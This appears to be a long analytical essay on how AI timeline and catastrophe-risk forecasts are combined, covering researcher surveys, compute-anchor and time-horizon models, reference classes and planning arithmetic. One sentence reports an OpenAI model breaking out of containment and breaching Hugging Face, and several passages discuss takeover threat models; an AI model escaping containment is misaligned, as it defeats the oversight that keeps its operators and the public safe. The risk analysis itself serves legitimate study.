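In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest published survey of AI researchers. Each respondent to a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and averaged the curves' probabilities. The combined forecast is therefore a mixture that gives every respondent equal weight, whatever analogue or argument they had in mind.

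The result was a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for machines able to take over every occupation was 2116. The dates should be close together, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. Question order may have contributed, because only the occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs.

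The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the probability by given years, and the other half gave the year at given probabilities. For the task question, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. Grace and colleagues pooled both groups, so the published date of 2047 is partly a compromise between the two formats.

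Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the same data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the method of combining answers has a large effect on the resulting forecast. Averaging people's years doesn't work, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. Averaging log-odds also fails, because a single answer of zero probability makes the combined probability zero.

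That left the mean and the median of the probabilities as workable choices. The median has the convenient property of giving the same curve whether one combines probabilities for each year or years for each probability. Adamczewski preferred it for that reason, with very low confidence that it was an improvement. He also put the task and occupation questions together with equal weight, and fitted more flexible curves, which made little difference:

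| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The second row is Adamczewski's figure for the survey's own method, which gives 2110 where the published paper has 2116. In the last row, the 20% date for all tasks is 17 years later and the 80% date is seven years earlier. This is partly because the last row adds the occupation question. But Adamczewski found the same pattern within each question. The median reaches low probabilities later than the mean and high probabilities earlier, so it gives a more confident forecast.

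The mean and median differ because the researchers disagree widely. When asked about automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near one, so a combined figure in the middle describes very few of them. They disagreed less on the task question. When Adamczewski combined the two questions, the middle half of responses for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

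Another method hides such a division completely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, draws each combined curve using "median parameters", the medians of the settings of the individual respondents' curves. With the usual families of curves, the result, like a blend, can have only one hump, even if half of the respondents expect AI soon and half expect it much later.

Adamczewski advises against reporting only the 50% year, and suggests saying that full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. He also checked 20 academic articles that cite the survey. Of the seven that reported an arrival date, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and none gave only the later one.

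Other groups give much earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, from an earlier round of its survey. That survey combines forecasts by taking the median of each person's median, which discards each person's uncertainty. The groups also used different definitions and attracted different people, so how the forecasts were combined explains only part of the gap.

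No method of averaging can correct an error that most respondents share. Researchers surveyed later, in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd contrasts this with OpenAI's publication of an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. The expert panel has also underestimated the pace of progress on some measures. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. In May, a test already found that one model could complete 3.1-hour tasks at that reliability. These errors are a reason to expect AGI earlier than the surveys suggest, though progress may be faster in mathematics and software than in other work.

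### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra mixed several analogues from nature. Cotra asked how much computation it would take, with the methods of the time, to train an AI system that could transform the economy. One low anchor was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Between them were a measure based on the size of the human genome and three based on training a neural network comparable to the brain.

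Cotra gave the childhood anchor a weight of 5%, the three neural-network anchors 65% together, and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each. The remaining 10% went to none of them. These are probability weights, because only one amount of computation can be the minimum that is needed. The chance of success by year t is then

P(t) = Σ wᵢ P(Cᵢ ≤ E(t))

where Cᵢ is the requirement under anchor i and E(t) is the "effective compute" available in year t. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. As AI Futures Project recounts in its history of these models, Cotra's median was 2050.

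In a model like this, the hazard depends on how fast effective compute grows. As an illustration, suppose AGI needs between 0 and 12 more tenfold increases in effective compute, with every amount equally likely. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold a year for five years and then tenfold a decade. The chance of AGI within five years is 5/12, or 42%. After that it rises by less than one percentage point a year, so it doesn't reach 50% until year 15. A forecast of "soon or much later" can therefore come from a single smooth distribution over the requirement, without mixing two rival analogues.

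In a 2022 update, Cotra moved the median ten years earlier, to 2040. A later model by Davidson added the effect of AI automating AI research. Its original median was also 2040, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in 2023, replaced the biological anchors with scaling laws, measured relationships between training computation and model performance.

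In an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar ran the Direct Approach with three sets of inputs for spending and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's inputs gave a median of 2036. Inputs from experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave 2052, and those from superforecasters gave 2065. The largest source of disagreement was the growth rate of spending on training, which was 34% to 91% a year in Epoch AI's inputs and 6% to 11% in the superforecasters'.

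The tournament's forecasters didn't believe the model's results, even when it used their own inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. If they treated the model as one part of a mixture, its weight could be at most 3.75 / 53, or about 7%. For the experts, who gave 16% against the model's 65%, the weight could be up to 25%. The direct question defined transformative AI as a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy, so some of the gap may reflect doubt that capable AI would cause such growth, but much of it probably reflects distrust of the model.

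### Mixing growth assumptions

More recent models extrapolate from AI's own record instead of comparing it with the brain. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predict when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method uses the time horizon, a measure developed by the testing organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability the time horizon was 15 minutes, and they estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months as of March 2025.

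Lifland and Jurkovic mixed three growth rules because nobody knew whether the doublings would keep the same pace. Lifland gave a 45% weight to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. This is a mixture rather than a blend because each simulated future follows one rule throughout.

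The effect is easy to reproduce with Lifland's central settings. A superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours, which is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. If the first doubling takes d months and each one takes r times as long as the last, n doublings take

d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months, or simply dn if r is 1.

| Growth rule | Lifland's weight | Time needed | Date |
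|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings get 10% shorter | 45% | 37 months | Spring 2028 |
| Doubling time stays constant | 45% | 73 months | Spring 2031 |
| Doublings get 10% longer | 10% | 168 months | Early 2039 |

These dates do not account for several parts of the full model, including AI speeding up its own development. Lifland's median in the full simulation was 2027, with an 80% chance of a date between 2025 and 2039. A revision the following month moved the median to 2029 and the range to 2026–2052.

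Under the accelerating rule, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the required time horizon has little effect on the forecast. Making it 1,000 times longer would add about five months, compared with 45 months if the doubling time stays constant. A critic who thinks the model sets too low a standard for a superhuman coder would therefore change the forecast much more by arguing against the accelerating rule than by arguing for a higher standard.

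The model also blends two trends. Its estimate of 4.5 months was a compromise between a doubling time of 7 months since 2019 and one of about 3.5 months since 2024. Todd faced the same kind of choice. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the estimate a range of 2.5 to 9 months, which includes both trends, but they put the most weight between them.

Lifland then used his judgement to add something like a catch-all. For the successor model in December 2025, he moved the median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He did this mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. As with the catch-all in the adoption example, doubt about the model shifted the tail much more than the middle.

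Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. Those results gave little reason to shift weight towards either group's timeline.

Evidence from late 2026 had a much larger effect. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They kept only the simulated futures that matched that figure, which amounts to giving every other future a likelihood of zero. In the remaining futures, the median date for an AI system that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers was February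 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters all concluded that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

The February date warrants caution for two reasons. First, METR said it would not be surprised by a true rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so keeping only futures that match 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Second, even the most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large. The remaining futures were the best in a set that had predicted the evidence poorly, so Lifland and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusions.

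## Forecasting the risk of catastrophe

Blending analogues that should be mixed can make the risk of catastrophe look too low or too high, depending on whether the forecaster averages probabilities, severities or hazards. The calculations below use illustrative numbers.

### One year, a threshold and a century

Suppose AI may resemble a dangerous technology, with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe next year, or a safe one, with a 0.01% chance. If the dangerous analogue has a weight of 10%, the chance of a catastrophe next year is

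0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.01% = 0.209%

The answer is the same whether the 10% is a share or a probability weight, because both methods use this sum. It changes only if the forecaster averages on another scale. For example, averaging log-odds gives 0.017%, about a twelfth as much, because a forecast very close to zero pulls the average down far.

Averaging severities can hide the risk completely. Suppose three analogues imply harms with severities of 1, 3 and 10, their weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, and any severity of 8 or more is a disaster. The blend has a severity of

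0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5

and shows no disaster, while the mixture gives a disaster a 10% chance. Allowing for error around each severity barely helps the blend. With a standard deviation of 1 for each analogue, quantile averaging puts the chance of disaster at about one in 50 million, and probability averaging puts it at 9.8%.

When the threshold is below the average, the blend overstates the risk instead. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* mentions planners who need to know the chance that a hospital will run out of beds. If beds run out at a severity of 2, a shortage is certain under the blend but has only a 40% chance under the mixture.

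Risks with the same average severity can carry different chances of catastrophe. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to spread their probability over five levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks, looking five years ahead. Three risks had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the chance of the top level of harm at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competition between AI developers. The margins of error overlap, so the true gap could be smaller.

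Over long periods, averaging hazards has the opposite effect and overstates the risk. The average hazard of 0.209% a year gives a risk over a century of 1 − e^(−0.209), or 18.9%. The mixture gives about half of that:

0.1 × (1 − e^(−2)) + 0.9 × (1 − e^(−0.01)) = 9.5%

| Years | Average of the hazards | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 30 | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 18.9% | 9.5% |
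| 300 | 46.6% | 12.6% |

If AI resembles the safe analogue, the risk over a century is only 1%, however dangerous the other analogue is, so the dangerous analogue can add at most 10 percentage points to the mixture's risk. Averaging the hazards would be right if a tenth of AI systems were of the dangerous kind and the total hazard grew in proportion to their number.

### What quiet years teach

Thirty years without a catastrophe had a probability of 54.9% under the dangerous analogue and 99.7% under the safe one. The weight on the dangerous analogue therefore falls from 10% to

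0.1 × 0.549 / (0.1 × 0.549 + 0.9 × 0.997) = 5.8%

and the risk for the following year falls from 0.21% to 0.12%. Quiet years are slow to reassure. The weight would take about 120 of them to reach 1%, and the four years since ChatGPT's release would lower it only to 9.3%.

Even this may be too reassuring, because the systems in use during the quiet years were weaker than the ones people worry about. Suppose the dangerous analogue's hazard is 0.01% until AI can escape human control, and 2% afterwards. If AI gains that ability in year 27, thirty quiet years lower the analogue's weight only to 9.5%. Similarly, decades of uneventful research on radioactivity before 1945 were poor evidence about the risk of nuclear war.

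Forecasters can abuse this argument by dismissing every safe year as a year of weak AI. To prevent that, they should say in advance which capabilities AI must have before they will count safe years as evidence. Weaker systems can also provide evidence about stronger ones if they fail in similar ways at lower stakes, or if their failures show how well companies respond.

Such failures have happened. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported in July that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. If an incident like that were three times as likely under the dangerous analogue, it would raise the analogue's weight from 10% to 25%, outweighing several decades of quiet. If careful companies were just as likely to have one, the weight wouldn't change.

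### The analogues in use

AI governance researchers often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Some study the years between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb, when scientists knew a bomb was possible but hadn't built one. Others adapt nuclear deterrence, arms control or safety regulation to AI. These works draw lessons for policy, which doesn't require AI to have the same chance of causing a catastrophe as nuclear weapons.

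Pandemics are another common comparison. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement compares the importance of these risks, not their causes. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* accepts that biological risks have inspired AI policies but argues that the differences between biological and AI risks are more compelling than the similarities.

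People who expect AI's dangers to be manageable tend to compare it to ordinary science and industry. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges calls AI roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way physics and biology are but perhaps more so, and wants society to reduce its risks in similar ways. Industrial accidents can also serve as a warning, because complex systems sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw.

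The most alarming analogue is one species displacing another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and suggested that humanity's fate could similarly come to depend on superintelligent machines. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* also draws on evolutionary biology, but argues that powerful agents often cooperate with or avoid each other, so even an AI with the wrong goals would be quite unlikely to eradicate people.

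Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, combined several of these classes into an estimate of the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction within 50 years:

| Reference class | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Species affected by the arrival of a more capable one | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | 0.07% |
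| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% |

The weighted arithmetic mean across all the classes was 3.75%. The geometric mean, calculated from the odds, was 0.03%, less than a hundredth of that. If the classes are rival accounts of what AI will be like, the arithmetic mean is the right one to use, because a mixture of the classes gives that probability.

But the estimates within each class are fragile. About half of all large animal species went extinct around the time humans arrived. Freitas-Groff also divided that half among the eight great ape species, since the seven besides humans caused no known extinctions, which gives 6.25%. Dividing it among 450 primate species gives 0.1%. The estimate for the product class is based on how often manufacturers recall cars or withdraw drugs, so using it for extinction assumes that any serious defect in AI would kill everyone.

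When forecasters estimate extinction risk from the record of past inventions, the result depends on how finely they divide history. Freitas-Groff started from a standard prior under which, after n harmless inventions, the next one has a 0.5 / (n + 1) chance of causing extinction. Counting seven harmless categories of invention gives about 6%, while counting eighty harmless individual inventions gives 0.6%. The estimate also depends heavily on the prior, because humans have never gone extinct.

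Freitas-Groff weighted the classes by judgement, giving the most weight to species and the next most to known extinction threats. In a forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested comparing AI's arrival with that of *Homo sapiens* among other kinds of human. Freitas-Groff found the extinction rate in that case very unclear but probably similar to the rate for species in general, and raised the weight on the species class.

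### Are the analogies chosen to persuade?

Critics object that people choose AI risk analogies for the picture they create, then treat the picture as an argument. For example, someone might compare training an AI to raising a chimpanzee that is charming when young but attacks its owner as an adult. A comparison to raising a golden retriever would suggest the opposite conclusion. The critics say that neither animal shows how real AI systems will behave, and they would prefer detailed arguments about how developers train and test those systems.

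Writers have many analogies to choose from. LawAI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 for AI, including a weapon, a brain, a demon and the next stage of evolution, and warns that each one makes some policies look more natural than others. Some writers are open about why they chose theirs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on nuclear arms control, partly to help readers grasp the stakes and urgency. Its other reasons include the long record of rival superpowers agreeing on ways to verify each other's conduct, and it says that adding more analogies would fragment its argument.

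Defenders reply that an analogy should be judged by the point it is used to make. The chimpanzee example is fair for showing that friendly behaviour in training might not last, as long as nobody uses it to show that this is likely. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses history in this way, pairing thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong with cases where something similar has already happened. Hatz adds that analogies can be useful even when the two cases differ, since we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

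Some defenders also doubt that there is an alternative. Nobody can examine an AI system that doesn't exist yet, and a forecaster who extends current trends still assumes that future systems will resemble present ones.

These replies justify using analogies to show what could happen, but they don't justify any particular probability. A forecaster who wants a probability has to choose a reference class by a stated rule and count all its members, including the reassuring ones. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* does this by counting 11 events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. The choice of class can still be disputed, but counting every member makes it harder to pick only frightening cases. Abadie's check of leaving out each analogue in turn would also show whether one alarming comparison accounts for most of the estimated risk.

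### What experts and superforecasters estimate

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophes in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these chances of AI causing one:

| By year | If AI progress is slow until 2030 | If AI progress is rapid until 2030 |
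|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A forecaster can mix the scenarios to get an overall figure. Using the probabilities that the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed gave the scenarios, the overall risk by 2100 is between 3% and 7%, depending on where the risk under moderate progress falls between the risks under the other two scenarios. This range is rough because it combines medians from different groups.

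Forecasters consider smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance.

The panel's figures are medians, which can be much lower than means when a minority is very worried. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) examines 1,321 answers from the October 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, and their mean estimate was 16.2%. The mean is the probability that results from mixing all the respondents' forecasts with equal weight. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so neither figure describes a consensus.

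Kauk also put the question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers agreed much more closely. That agreement is weak evidence because the models probably learned from many of the same texts, including published surveys, so they can't be counted as 241 independent forecasters.

The method of averaging matters most when two groups disagree sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 10%, while averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%.

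In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, domain experts and superforecasters differed about tenfold in their estimates of the risk from AI. Past accuracy doesn't settle which group deserves more weight. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered a few years, and skill at answering them may not carry over to forecasts that span a century.

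Saeri and colleagues report higher figures partly because they define catastrophe more broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts gave an average probability of at least 10% that the harm would reach that level by 2030 if society made no extra effort to prevent it. Axios described the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of harm that could kill millions, but a purely financial loss of more than $100 billion would also count as a catastrophe.

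Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability of the 18 risks, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. It would therefore be wrong to combine them as if they were independent. Eighteen independent 10% risks would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the same few events would cause most of the catastrophes, the chance could be close to 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk.

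### Planning for the average or for the worst

A government that plans for average severity can end up with a plan that suits none of the analogues. Suppose AI harm will have a severity of 1, 3 or 10, with the same 60%, 30% and 10% weights as before. Protection costs $1 billion for each unit of severity, and each unit without protection causes either $5 billion or $20 billion of damage. The expected total cost, in billions of dollars, is:

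| Severity the government prepares for | Damage of $5 billion a unit | Damage of $20 billion a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the most likely) | 8.5 | 31.0 |
| 2.5 (the blend) | 7.0 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 17.0 |
| 10 (the worst) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Preparing for 2.5 is never the best plan. Raising protection from 3 to 10 helps the government only if the worst analogue is right, which has a 10% chance, so it is worth buying when the damage it would prevent in that case is more than ten times its cost.

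Waiting for evidence could be cheaper still. If the government learns which analogue is right in time to build exactly what it needs, it will spend $2.5 billion on average. But if the harm comes first, the average damage will be $12.5 billion in the cheaper case or $50 billion in the more expensive one. Waiting beats the best plan in the table only if the chance of learning too late is below 40% in the cheaper case, or 16% in the more expensive one.

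Forecasters disagree about how much warning there will be before an AI catastrophe. Some members of the Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Others thought rapid progress would leave too little time. Years without a disaster change the weights on the historical analogues slowly, so a government that plans to wait needs better evidence, such as tests of dangerous capabilities and reports of near misses.

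Hedging means taking measures now that would help under several analogues. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how practical, cost-effective precautions would change the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers. Mean severity fell by about half a point or less on the five-point scale, so a government looking at average severity could have dismissed these precautions as minor.

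*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead plans for the worst component of the mixture. It calls for all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate a halt to the race to build superintelligence. In support, it cites estimates of the probability of catastrophe by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (10% to 25%). At probabilities that high, even very expensive protection could be worthwhile.

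### When a small component takes over

The same arithmetic can let a badly supported analogue determine the whole plan. Suppose the forecaster adds one with a weight of 0.1% and a severity of 10,000. Average severity rises from 2.5 to about 12.5, and four-fifths of it comes from the new analogue. Adding a zero to that analogue's severity would make its contribution ten times as large, without any new evidence. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger without a weapon gets a wallet by promising an enormous reward that the victim can't quite rule out.

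Drastic precautions can have unlikely but terrible consequences. A long ban on AI might delay a vaccine during a pandemic, or leave the technology to a less careful government. A forecaster who includes unlikely disasters from building AI but none from banning it has largely decided in advance to favor a ban. Gyges rejects a ban on more basic grounds, denying that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

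Freitas-Groff argues that AI risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because the reference classes support concern without speculation. The panel's medians of 2% and 10% by 2100 are also far too high to dismiss as remote. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, though their broad definition of catastrophe makes that threshold easier to reach.

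The objection is therefore strong against an analogue with a tiny, invented weight, and much weaker against one that many informed people take seriously. For cases in between, the government can cut the analogue's weight to a tenth of its original value and see whether the best plan changes. In the example with $20 billion of damage per unit, reducing the worst analogue's weight from 10% to 1% changes the best plan from preparing for 10 units to preparing for 3. At the lower weight, protection against the other 7 units would cost $7 billion and prevent only $1.4 billion of expected damage, so the government should investigate whether that analogue applies before paying for all the extra protection.
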